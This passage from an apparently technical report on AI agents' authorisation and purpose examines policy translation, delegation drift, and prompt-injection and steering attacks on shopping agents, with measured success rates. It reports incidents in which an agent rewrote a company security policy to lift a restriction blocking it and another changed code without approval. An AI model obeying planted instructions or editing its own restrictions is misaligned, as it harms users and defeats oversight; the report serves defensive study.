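Now suppose the log shows that the doctor sent an unclear X-ray to his practice before making a diagnosis. The best plan for treatment requires this, but the auditor still can't conclude that treatment was his purpose. Tschantz and colleagues consider a doctor who gains 9 points of profit each time he sends a record, and claim that the same plan would be best for this doctor too.

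By their own numbers, though, a doctor who cared only about profit would also send the clear X-rays, and would have no reason to make a diagnosis afterwards, because it would earn him nothing. Their conclusion still holds if the doctor wants the money but also wants to avoid suspicion. He would then send only the unclear X-rays and diagnose his patients, exactly as a conscientious doctor would. Tschantz and colleagues describe such a doctor as having "tenable deniability".

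The correction also shows how a longer history can help. Out of 100 patients, a conscientious doctor would expect to send about 10 records to the practice, while a doctor who cared only about profit would send all 100. The auditor would soon notice the second doctor, but would still miss a profit-seeking doctor who was careful to avoid detection.

#### Ruling a purpose out

Let *L* be the set of behaviours that could have produced the log, and *B* the set of behaviours that the best plans for some purpose could produce. If the two sets have nothing in common,

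$$L \cap B = \varnothing$$

then the person wasn't planning for that purpose. If they overlap, the person may or may not have been, because a plan for something else could lead to the same behaviour. An incomplete log makes *L* larger and an overlap more likely. If the hospital hadn't recorded whether the X-ray was clear, for example, the auditor couldn't have caught the doctor in the first case.

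What the auditor can prove therefore depends on how the hospital words its rule:

| Rule | No overlap with plans for the named purpose | Some overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Send records only for treatment | The doctor broke the rule | Inconclusive |
| Don't send records for profit | The doctor obeyed the rule | Inconclusive |

Under either rule, an audit can reach a firm conclusion only by ruling a purpose out. It can therefore prove a violation of the treatment rule but not compliance, which Tschantz and colleagues call "practically impossible" to prove. The reverse is true of the profit rule, where an audit can prove only compliance.

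This work contradicts one half of Bhatia and Neuman's argument and supports the other. Purpose can be formally defined, at least when somebody can model the situation and score how well each action serves the purpose. But even with that definition and a complete log, the auditor may not be able to tell which purpose the doctor had.

The method would also be hard to use at an enforcement point. Tschantz and colleagues designed it mainly for audits after the event. One check of a model with 16,250 states took between about four and 70 minutes on a small laptop. A modern server would be much faster, but someone would still have to build the model for each kind of task.

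Tschantz and colleagues don't think it matters much that an audit can't confirm a purpose. At worst, they write, the person "is still doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons". This is reasonable for the careful doctor, whose patients receive the same tests and diagnoses as they would from a conscientious one. It's much less reassuring in Dana's case. The company's log ends when the record reaches her work folder, and up to then she has done exactly what an honest colleague would have done. The harm comes later, when she gives the record to her new employer.

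## Translating a stated purpose into enforceable rules

Dana's company could require an open complaint before each export, but somebody would first have to decide that "handling complaints" means exporting only the records of customers who have complained. Similarly, somebody or something had to turn "buy me a racket and some balls" into a permitted shop and a limit of $299.99. An enforcement point only compares actions with limits like these and doesn't interpret what anyone wanted. Critics of infrastructure controls object that this just moves the interpretation to an earlier stage, where a person or a model can still get it wrong.

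The objection is right, but it matters where the interpretation happens. Zaitsev distrusts language because an attacker or a compromised agent may be lying. A user who asks for a racket usually isn't lying, so whoever translates the request mostly has to resolve vagueness.

### From a request to a stored rule

Suppose Marta has a meeting in Lisbon at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and tells her company's agent, "Handle my travel." A careful system might turn this into a rule in six steps.

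| Step | What happens to the request | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted request | The software uses Marta's own message and ignores the text of emails, which strangers can write | Marta hasn't mentioned that she can't sleep on planes |
| Inferred task | A model takes the message to mean flights and a hotel for the Lisbon meeting | She may also want the agent to cancel an earlier booking |
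| Proposed permissions | The model suggests one return flight and one hotel, for at most $900 in total | The $900 is a guess |
| Organisational policy | Software removes whatever the company forbids, such as business class | The company's rules may be out of date |
| User review | Marta approves the limits or corrects them | She may not notice what is missing |
| Stored or signed rule | The enforcement point compares each booking with the limits | It enforces any earlier mistake exactly |

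For the fourth step, *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that companies should limit agents through their existing access rules, because nobody can list every operation an agent may perform. This saves a lot of work, but those rules determine only which systems Marta may use. They don't determine which of those systems the Lisbon trip requires.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as folders and databases. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably because resources have names and can be listed, whereas tasks are often too open-ended to list. The paper therefore recommends using resource limits as the foundation, with a model to translate the user's words into them.

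In an example from South and colleagues, a user allows an agent to read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. The model lists the project's resources, denies access to "financials2023", and gives the user the resulting policy to correct or approve. However, the user excluded financial folders in general, while the policy denies access to only one by name. If a colleague later adds a folder called "budget" to the project, a rule that allows access to everything else in projectAlpha would let the agent open it. South and colleagues leave for future work the question of how robust such translations are.

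### Two errors in one travel rule

Suppose Marta's agent finds 40 itineraries for her trip, and 8 of them would suit her. A loose rule requires only that she arrive before the meeting and spend at most $900. It allows 20 itineraries, including all 8 suitable ones. A tight rule requires a direct flight, arrival by Monday evening, a hotel near the meeting and a total of at most $600. It allows 5 itineraries, 4 of which suit her.

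| Result | Loose rule | Tight rule |
|---|---|---|
| Itineraries admitted | 20 | 5 |
| Unsuitable itineraries admitted | 12 | 1 |
| Suitable itineraries blocked | 0 | 4 |
| Chance that a random permitted itinerary is unsuitable | 60% | 20% |

Tightening the rule blocks 11 more bad itineraries but also blocks 4 good ones. The software enforces both rules perfectly, so neither error would show up as a fault in the enforcement point.

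A real agent wouldn't choose at random. A good one might nearly always find one of the 8 suitable itineraries under the loose rule, and then the looseness would do little harm. But if hidden text on a hotel's website steered the agent's choice, the loose rule would let it book any of the 12 unsuitable itineraries. Under the tight rule, if the 4 suitable itineraries sell out, the agent can book only the one that doesn't suit Marta, even though 4 others that would suit her are still on sale.

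A rule that admitted exactly the right 8 would have to include whatever makes them suitable, and "handle my travel" doesn't contain that information.

### Testing the intent certificate

Zhu and Wang tested how well models carry out this translation. Their intent certificate contains a hash of the request, the permitted kinds of action, limits on records and amounts, a confidence score and an expiry time. For example, if a user asks for "a new entry for yesterday with amount 23.50", the certificate should cap the amount at about 23.50, so that an entry for 2,350 fails. When confidence is low, the system prompts the user to clarify instead of acting.

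In the main test, three open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) wrote the certificates and planned the actions for 34 invented tasks, three times each. In 198 of the 306 trials, the request was ambiguous or the trial included an attempt to push the agent beyond it. None of these 198 trials ended in an unsafe action, but in 40 the system accepted an unsafe draft, meaning it saved an action that went beyond the request so that someone could review it. In 24 of the 40, the amount was larger than requested. In the other 16, a misleading tool description had led the model to present a deletion as the creation of a record.

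The other 108 trials used harmless requests, and the system completed none of them without review. It produced a usable draft in 36. Most of the rest failed because the model wrote a malformed tool call.

The absence of unsafe actions is weak evidence that the certificates work, because the underlying system already saves risky changes as drafts. In a separate test with scripted actions, it carried out nothing unsafe even without certificates. Zhu and Wang didn't run the three models without certificates, and they acknowledge that this leaves the certificates' own effect unknown.

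The results suggest that the weak step is writing the certificate. On 55 requests, the models identified the kind of action correctly 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, but the exact resources only 18% to 58% of the time. When Zhu and Wang wrote the certificates themselves, the system accepted no action beyond the request in 176 scripted cases. Since they also wrote the tasks, this mostly confirms that the software properly enforces a correct certificate.

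Zhu and Wang also rescored the recorded trials with a stricter check, which required amounts and resources in a standard form. Unsafe drafts fell from 40 to 0, but useful ones also fell, from 36 to 15. This tradeoff resembles the choice between Marta's two rules. The benefit may be smaller on new tasks because Zhu and Wang designed the check after seeing which trials had failed.

### Writing a policy for each task

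#### Conseca

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype in which a model writes a new policy for every request. The model receives the request and whatever context the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses. It never receives the text of emails, so an attacker can't use an email to influence the policy. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

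One sample request is to get unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. Conseca generates a policy that lets the agent send emails from the user's account to addresses at work.com if the subject contains "urgent", and forbids deleting anything. The model also writes an explanation of each rule for people to read.

Even this short policy contains two translation errors. The subject pattern is case-sensitive, so it would block a reply with the subject "Re: URGENT". According to the explanation, the recipient must be a user on the work email list, but the rule accepts any address at work.com. A user who read only the explanation would approve a stricter rule than the one the software enforces. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that explanations match the rules.

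Tsai and Bagdasarian ran an agent on 20 office tasks, five times each. On average, it completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. A fixed rule could not have blocked the forwarding in the other tasks and allowed it in this one, because whether to forward the messages depends on the user's request. However, they tested an early prototype with only one planted email, and they call the results preliminary.

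#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also has a model write the first policy from the user's request, but revises the policy as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes adding permission to read emails and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model might propose permission for that too.

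A *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, looks for any tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, and *P′* is the proposed replacement, the update takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other update needs approval, including one that removes ten permissions and adds one. The solver can determine exactly whether an update would allow something new, but somebody still has to decide whether the addition serves the user's purpose. The permissions to post to Slack and to forward the inbox both came from text in an email.

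Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model, both running the agent and writing the policies.

| Setup | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updated policy, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The third row, the main result, comes from a setup that imitates a careless user by approving every expansion the solver flags. The 1.0% is therefore due to the model that wrote the policies, not the solver. Progent had less to improve when Claude Sonnet 4 ran the agent, since only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

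On ASB, another set of tests with planted instructions, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think that people would also struggle to tell these tools apart unless they already knew which ones to trust. Rules written by hand with that knowledge reduced the rate to zero.

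*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on whether its policies are correct and complete, and that hostile text in a tool's results could cause a policy update to loosen restrictions. The solver would detect the loosening, but there is no comparable check on the first policy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can produce a policy that grants more authority than the task needs.

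### What interpreting early gains

Defenders of infrastructure controls can concede all this and still argue that one early interpretation is safer than a judgement at every step. Suppose an agent reads 20 web pages, each with a hidden instruction, and a judge misses the resulting bad action 5% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

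If the system writes a rule before opening those pages, the rule stays the same no matter how many of them are hostile. The attacker can still exploit what the rule allows, such as Marta's 12 unsuitable itineraries, but can't make it allow more.

An early rule also gives the user something specific to correct. Marta can look at "one return flight and one hotel, for at most $900" and notice that the hotel limit is too low or that the return date is missing. Asking her to approve every search and booking separately would take longer and probably make her less attentive. But she needs to see the rule that the software will enforce, because a summary can differ from that rule, as Conseca's example shows.

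The drawback of interpreting a purpose early is that less information is available. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a request to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". A policy writer that can't read the email can't know which actions to allow. The developer could trust the manager's emails, but then anyone who took over the manager's account could influence the policy.

Progent's results suggest a compromise. Updating the policy during a task led to fewer successful attacks than keeping the first policy unchanged, because updates can tighten a policy as well as loosen it. For instance, once the agent had learned the user's Slack name, a new rule allowed messages only to her. The safest fully automatic setup accepted every update that narrowed the agent's permissions and refused every update that expanded them. But it would also have stopped the agent from completing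 the tasks in Alice's email, because those needed permissions that the first policy lacked.

### Unstated preferences and changed plans

However good the translation is, it can't include what nobody expressed. Tsai and Bagdasarian list two fundamental limits on their method: the policy writer's understanding of the user's preferences and the limited context it may use. A model could ask Marta about overnight flights, but only if it identified them as relevant. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest tuning models to individual users, which would help if Marta's past trips resembled this one. It would help less if her last three trips were family holidays, from which the model might learn that she likes hotels near the beach.

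An attacker can exploit the same lack of information without breaking a rule. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that get an agent to favour the attacker's product among valid options, because these attacks need only the permissions the task already requires.

A rule can also become wrong after Marta approves it. If the organisers move the meeting to Thursday, a flight that gets her there for Tuesday morning still satisfies every limit. An expiry time helps a little. Zhu and Wang's certificates can lapse after a set time, after a number of conversation turns, or once the action is complete, and their sample certificate lasts five minutes. But the expiry time is set in advance and doesn't change when the meeting does. A shorter expiry time also means translating the request more often, and each translation could get the amount or the date wrong.

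News of a change often arrives through an untrustworthy channel. An email saying that the meeting is now on Thursday may be genuine, or an attacker may have written it to make the agent rebook. The system may enforce an outdated rule if it ignores the email, but accepting the email lets whoever sent it change the rule. Asking Marta would resolve this, if she knows about the change and is available.

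### Drift from one agent to the next

Agents may translate a task several more times as they pass it on. *Security Considerations for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a draft by Huawei engineers on the IETF's website, defines *drift* as a divergence between the original intent and the resulting plan or actions, over time or as agents transform the request.

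Suppose Marta's agent asks a flight agent to "find the cheapest flight to Lisbon that arrives before 9 a.m. on Tuesday". The flight agent tells a booking agent to buy a seat on a flight that lands at 8:10. Each instruction is a reasonable reading of the one before, but Marta has only 50 minutes to leave the airport and cross the city by 9. Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because each agent already has less authority than the one that called it.

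An overall limit can also be lost when an agent delegates to several others. Marta's agent has $900 for the whole trip. If it gives the flight agent and a hotel agent a limit of $900 each, neither has more authority than Marta's agent, but together they can spend $1,800.

Jiang and colleagues describe both kinds of failure. Constraints can disappear when an agent receives only the previous agent's reply and not the full conversation. Meaning can also shift gradually as each agent reinterprets an ambiguous instruction, even when every message arrives intact. Signing the messages would not catch this, because signatures expose tampering and no message has been altered. According to Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, later agents may continue from a wrong subtask under a false premise and make the original error worse. Drift can also occur when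 agents don't hand off work. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, cite research in which agents that debated a problem at length moved away from their original question.

Jiang and colleagues want a verifiable link between the original intent, each instruction derived from it and the limits of the authority behind it. A system that detects drift should refuse the action or ask for confirmation. Such a link can prove that the order for the 8:10 flight came from Marta's request, but deciding whether the order still serves her request takes judgement. Attenuation has a similar weakness at the start of the chain because, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes, the choice of the original scope may depend on a model.

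A system could compare each subtask with the user's original words, as SentinelAgent does, but it would then depend again on a judge that reads text and makes errors. Zhu and Wang instead propose returning to the user between steps. For the request "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the first certificate allows only reading and summarising. The system issues a second certificate, for the deletion, after the user chooses a record.

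Marta's agent could work the same way by showing her the flights and getting a new certificate for the one she picks. The last translation would then start from her choice, and she would probably reject the 8:10 arrival. But she would have to be available to choose each flight, which is part of the work she wanted to hand over.

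## Authorised actions that failed the user's purpose

Dana's export and Marta's flight are invented, but researchers have produced the same kind of failure in working software. Most of the evidence concerns AP2, because a shopping agent has to read merchants' product descriptions before it can prepare a purchase for signing.

### Three studies of AP2

The earliest study, from January 2026, is small. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a system of four agents, one each for the shopper, merchant, payment processor and credential provider. All four ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and followed AP2's procedure for a user who is present.

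The task in every trial was to buy basketball shoes for outdoor use. The agent ranked the shoes sensibly in ten ordinary trials. In ten more, one product's description contained text meant to influence the agent, and the agent ranked that product first every time. Six of those rankings plainly contradicted what the user wanted, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the text's influence was less clear. In the last ten trials, a dishonest user tried to reach other customers' data, and the agent exposed it twice. With so few trials, the true exposure rate could plausibly be from 6% to 51%.

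*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) identifies the AP2 version in that study as 0.1. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues analysed version 0.2 in August 2026, listed 48 threats and rated eight as high risk. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so they built their own and demonstrated five attacks that cover all eight high-risk threats. They give no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

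In one demonstration, a mandate departs from the user's request before it is signed. A user asks for one camera at no more than $50. A checking agent is supposed to warn the user if the proposed limits differ from the request, but an update to its instructions has made it more lenient. Misleading information from the merchant then leads the shopping agent to propose a limit of $80, with no restriction on who receives the money. The user receives no warning and approves the $80 limit shown on the approval screen. The merchant charges $80 for the camera, and the payment passes every check because it is within the signed limit.

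A careful user could have stopped this purchase, since the screen showed the $80. Aviv and colleagues recommend that fixed code reject any maximum above the user's own limit. This would work for the camera because the user gave a number, but many requests don't include one.

#### The test of seventeen Google models

In the largest of the three studies, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (September 2026), Louck, Dvir and Stulman ran Google's unmodified sample code for AP2 version 0.2.0. They tested one of its two shopping agents, the one for purchases where the user is present. This agent leaves the limits in its mandates empty. They measured three effects of misleading text from a merchant, using the small Gemini models that the sample agents specify or their successors.

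| Effect of the merchant's text | Model | Trials | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up another customer's payment method | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% (79–96%) |
| The cart differs from what the shop displayed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% (42–69%) |
| The agent chooses a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% (63–81%) |

None of these attacks breaks a signature. The agent looks up payment methods before there is a cart to sign. The merchant signs an altered cart like any other, and the hash matches because the software computes it from the altered version. When the text changes which product the agent chooses, the cart contains a genuine product at its advertised price, so it matches the listing.

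The researchers reworded the text between rounds to make the attacks on lookups and carts more effective. The success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90% for lookups, and from 14% to 34% and then 56% for carts. An attacker could do the same because the sample agent is public, but these rates apply to a persistent attacker, not a typical dishonest shop.

*Steering*, or changing the agent's choice, is the hardest attack to prevent. The other two attacks rely on instructions to the agent, and developers can train a model not to follow instructions it finds on a product page. Steering uses a false claim about the products, and a shopping agent can't ignore all such claims because it needs information about products to choose between them.

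Louck and colleagues repeated the steering test on other models and systems. Besides AP2's own software, they used uAgents, a framework for building agents, and CoralOS, which coordinates agents in a marketplace.

| Where they tested steering | Success rate | Without the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Seventeen Google model builds | 23.3% to 73.3%, depending on the build | |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 41.1% | |
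| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% | |
| uAgents | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| CoralOS | 29 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Google's consumer assistant, reading a web page | 7 to 12 of 12, depending on the wording | 0 of 12 |

The consumer assistant rejected the most effective false statement in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but accepted it in all twelve trials when it appeared on a web page, where a merchant would put it. A more expensive version of the assistant accepted it in 11 of 13 trials. The samples are small, but the assistant never made the mistake when the page lacked the statement, so the statement was almost certainly the cause.

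Claude Opus 5 resisted steering by declining to recommend the unfamiliar product, checking with the merchant or suggesting a third option. This suggests that developers can train a model to verify a merchant's claims before acting on them. But Louck and colleagues found that neither a model's vendor, its price nor its general ability reliably predicted resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first seemed to resist completely, but only because the test cut its replies short before they named a product. When the test allowed longer replies, steering succeeded 61.9% of the time.

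Some models that reject instructions still accept false factual claims. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a merchant's instruction in 7 of 90 cases but acted on a factual claim in 9 of 32. The two sets of cases differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Across 27 builds from six organisations, factual claims succeeded 71.8% of the time.

These tests measured what the agents recommended, and no human shoppers took part. In a real purchase, a user who was present would see the product and its price before approving. Some users would probably notice that the agent had picked an expensive item, but they might not know there was a cheaper one.

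### Checking the cart against the shop's listing

Louck and colleagues also tested how much AP2's limits would have helped if the sample agent had used them. They took recorded attacks in which models had accepted false claims and checked the results against a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount. The payee list stopped all 634 payments to the wrong party. When set at the displayed price of $349, the maximum stopped all 534 inflated prices, because those carts came to $401.35. It stopped none of the 597 unrequested extras, because they left the total unchanged. A tight maximum also stopped all 567 carts with the more expensive product, but a generous one let them through.

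A-VIP is a proposed set of additional checks that run in ordinary code outside the model. One check prevents the agent from choosing the account, so it can't request another customer's payment method. The agent submits only its session number, and the credential provider uses it to identify the logged-in user. The provider then returns a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant.

Another check compares the cart with the listing. When the shop displays its products, the software records the identifier, price and currency of each one. It accepts a cart only if every item matches this record, the quantities don't exceed the request and the total is correct. The payment must also go to the merchant that displayed the product. In the tennis order, this check would catch a racket listed at $239 but priced at $275 in the cart, or a $12 grip that the shop never displayed.

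In tests, these checks rejected all seven kinds of altered cart and raised no false alarms. But they depend on an accurate record of the listing. Louck and colleagues assume that an honest shopping agent makes this record, whereas AP2's guidance is that designers should treat every agent as a potential attacker. A real system would need to create the record with code that the model can't influence.

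The checks rejected none of the 68 steered carts that the researchers gave them, since each cart matched the listing. A-VIP therefore has a separate rule for steering. If the user hasn't stated a budget and the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest match, the user has to confirm the choice. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. The other eight requests included a budget, so the rule didn't apply.

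Louck and colleagues claim that stating a budget removes these interruptions without reducing protection, but this is hard to reconcile with the rule as they describe it. Suppose the tennis shop sells the $239 racket and another for $279, and a false statement leads the agent to choose the second. With the balls, the total is $297, under the user's limit of $299.99. Because the user stated a budget, the rule wouldn't require confirmation. The budget would limit the loss, but the user would pay $40 more than necessary without being warned.

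Louck and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in the rule. It doesn't help if the user approves without reading, or if the merchant promotes an unsuitable product at the lowest price. Software also has to decide which products "match" the request, which requires some interpretation of what the user wanted.

### Purpose failures and ordinary bugs

Some of these attacks succeed because a component lacks a check it should have. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) catalogues 33 such flaws across three platforms, all exploitable whichever model the agent uses. Of the 14 in AP2 version 0.2.0, three are gaps in the specification and the rest are mistakes in Google's sample code. Louck demonstrated one of the 14 on a running service and established the others by analysing the code.

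One flaw is a *race condition*, in which the result depends on timing. A payment token should work only once, but if two requests arrive together, both may check the token before either marks it as used, and both purchases then go through. In tests with two processes, this happened in 30% of trials when the gap between checking and marking was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57% when it was two milliseconds. Routing every request through a single gate that checked and marked the token in one step reduced the rate to zero. Other flaws affect the code that tracks budgets and repeat purchases.

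A practical way to separate bugs from failures of purpose is to ask whether the problem would remain if every component worked as its designers intended.

| Failure | Would it remain? |
|---|---|
| Someone uses one payment token twice | No, if the software checks and marks the token in a single step |
| The agent retrieves another customer's payment method | No, if the credential provider accepts only requests for the logged-in user |
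| The cart contains an item that the shop never displayed | No, if the software compares the cart with the listing |
| A false statement steers the agent to a more expensive product | Yes, if the product and price are within the user's limits |

Louck instead groups the attacks by whether their success depends on the model. That would put the credential lookup with steering, because some models refuse both. But an ordinary access check can prevent the lookup without a better model, and Google has accepted the lookup problem as a moderate-severity bug. Louck and colleagues' report on steering was still under review when they published their study.

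The study by Aviv and colleagues gives some further evidence for this distinction. They wrote a scanner that looks for weaknesses in AP2 software and tested it with 18 planted threats. The scanner found all nine threats that concerned identity, trust in other software or the state of a transaction. It missed four of the other nine, which could make a mandate differ from what the user meant. The sample is small, and the researchers planted the threats in their own system, but the result fits the idea that automated checks are better at finding missing safeguards than at recognising a wrong purpose.

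### Two incidents without an attacker

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, disclosed two incidents in March 2026 in which agents at Fortune 50 companies caused trouble without an attacker. The evidence for both is Kurtz's account, which VentureBeat reported without naming the companies or publishing any logs. CrowdStrike sells monitoring meant to catch such incidents.

In the first incident, a chief executive's agent tried to fix a problem but didn't have permission to make the change. It then rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. The agent passed every identity check, and the company noticed the new policy by accident.

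The company hadn't permitted the original fix, but it had apparently given the agent enough access to change the rule that blocked it. An infrastructure control could have prevented that change without any judgement about purpose. Anderson's rule that a program must not be able to alter the component that checks it would forbid any agent from editing its own restrictions. VentureBeat reported that no vendor at the conference, including CrowdStrike, offered a dedicated detector for agents that change their own rules. CrowdStrike's sensor could, however, record a change to a policy file.

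Zaitsev recommends that an agent never have more privileges than the person it works for. This might not have helped here, because a chief executive may well have the authority to change the security policy.

The second incident involved about 100 agents that communicated through Slack. One agent found a defect in some code and passed the job on, and another changed the code without any person's approval. The team found out afterwards. VentureBeat doesn't report whether the change fixed the defect properly. If it did, the agents may have done what the team wanted, but in a way the team had never agreed to. An enforcement point could block code changes that lack a person's signature.

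Neither case clearly shows an authorised action that failed the user's purpose. The branch clean-up that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log comes closer, because the user had asked for a clean-up, but perhaps not on the shared server. The source is also more credible, since Anthropic makes the agent, keeps the log and has little reason to invent an incident that makes its product look bad.

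Permissions can also outlast the purpose a company granted them for. Etay Maor, an executive at the security company Cato Networks, told VentureBeat that companies try out agents, lose interest and leave them running with working credentials. An abandoned agent's actions could still pass every check months after its trial ended.

### Ten purchases within the limit

An agent can also exceed what an organisation intended through a series of actions that are each harmless. Suppose a company lets an agent subscribe to software for its staff, as long as no subscription costs more than $500 a month. The finance director expects the agent to spend about $2,000 a month in total, but nobody has made this a rule. The agent buys ten subscriptions at $450 a month each:

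$$450 \le 500 \quad \text{for each purchase, but} \quad 10 \times 450 = 4{,}500 > 2{,}000$$

Every purchase passes the check, but the total is more than twice what the director expected. A monthly cap of $2,000 would solve this problem. It would allow four subscriptions ($1,800) and refuse the fifth, which would bring the total to $2,250.

But suppose each subscription has a minimum term of a year. The four that the cap allows then commit the company to

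$$4 \times 450 \times 12 = 21{,}600$$

dollars, although the software has counted only $1,800 so far. To cap the whole commitment, it would have to record the length of each contract as well as the price. With a cap of $10,000 on commitments, the agent could buy one subscription for $5,400, but a second would bring the total to $10,800 and fail.

Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, argues that companies need to control what an agent's purchases commit them to collectively. Ten permitted purchases might make a company dependent on one supplier, spread its sensitive data across several services or create overlapping contracts. A rule can limit some of these effects, provided that somebody decides what to count:

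| What a rule can cap | What the software has to record | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid in a month | Every payment | Later payments under the same contracts |
| Money committed | The price and minimum term of each contract | The cost of switching to another supplier |
| Number of contracts with one supplier | Which company is behind each service | How badly the business would cope without that supplier |
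| Customer records sent to suppliers | The number of records in each transfer | What a supplier could learn by combining them |

A cap needs a number, and in some cases nobody knows the right one. A company can limit an agent to three contracts with one supplier, but a single contract for its payroll system may create more dependence than ten for design tools. According to Thoughtworks, experienced employees often know why a spending rule exists and when to make an exception, but much of this knowledge has never been written down. Someone would have to write it down before software could apply it.

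A spending cap also misses things that cost nothing. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking each new permission or resource against everything the agent already holds. One of its sample rules lets an agent hold permission to read sensitive data or to publish externally, but not both at once. Another limits how many free helper programs an agent can enrol, counting a program with several names only once. These rules are exact, but they cover only the combinations that somebody thought to forbid.

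#### Combining permitted information

Information is harder to cap than money because combining facts can reveal something more sensitive than any of them alone. For example, an agent may be allowed to look up each team's total salary bill and the dates on which people joined. If one team's bill rises by $90,000 in a month when only one person joined and nothing else changed, the agent can work out that person's salary without opening their pay record.

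*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls this problem *aggregation inference* and describes it as unsolved in general. It cites an attack that split legitimate requests into subtasks that were each harmless but together broke a security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. The paper also cites a monitor that tracks which results depend on which data and raised compliance with a set of policies from 48% to 93%. Such tracking helps, but someone still has to write policies that identify the dangerous combinations.

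Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms and found that eight did nothing to limit an agent's cumulative use of information to what its task required. The other two, information-flow control and tokens that record where data came from, limited it only partly. The comparison covers the 89 sources they reviewed, so a solution may exist elsewhere.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) formally defines the wider problem, in which every step satisfies the rule for that step but one or more sequences of steps together violate a policy for the whole system. Such a policy can cover, for example, the user's task, the purpose of a disclosure or the total amount of information someone has agreed to share. A monitor can enforce some such policies by keeping a history, as it does for a budget. Other violations appear only when someone compares several runs, as in Schneider's example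 of the stranger who learns whether a customer has paid.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes keeping a record of each file's *lineage*, meaning all the sources that contributed to it. If an agent creates a file $z'$ from files $z_1$ to $z_k$, the new file inherits every source of the originals:

$$L(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} L(z_i)$$

A summary made from a staff list and a salary report would keep a record of both sources, even if it quoted neither. The enforcement point could then refuse to send the summary outside the company. The record also matters when a person has to approve the action. The approval screen only has to highlight the address if the recipient is forbidden, but when an allowed recipient would get a summary that combines files that should stay separate, the person needs to see where its contents came from.

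## Combining fixed rules, intent estimates and human approval

Before the shopping agent pays $257 for the racket and balls, it could show the user that the purchase is within the limits and that the estimated chance it is what the user wanted is 70%. Bhatia and Neuman propose that all systems report this way, with rule conformance as a pass or a fail and intent fidelity as an estimate that is explicitly uncertain. An action goes ahead only if it passes the rules and the estimate reaches a threshold, which is higher for actions that are harder to reverse.

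One objection is that a score nobody can validate only renames the problem. Bhatia and Neuman reply that the score shows users the uncertainty, while the word "verified" hides it. This is partly convincing, since a user who sees 70% knows there is some doubt. But 70% normally means that about 70 in every 100 such purchases turn out right, and nobody can check that here, so "unsure" might be a more honest label.

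### How sure the agent should be

Bhatia and Neuman don't give a formula for the threshold, but comparing two costs produces a simple one. Let *p* be the probability that an action is what the user wants, *L* the loss they couldn't recover if it isn't, and *c* the cost of interrupting them to ask. Acting without asking is worthwhile if

$$(1-p)\,L < c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

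Suppose each question costs the user $2 worth of time. For a restaurant booking with a $5 cancellation fee, the agent needs to be more than 60% sure that the user wants it before booking without asking. For a nonrefundable $500 deposit, it needs to be more than 99.6% sure. An intent check would have to be extremely well calibrated to tell 99.6% from 98%, so in practice the agent should ask before nearly every such payment.

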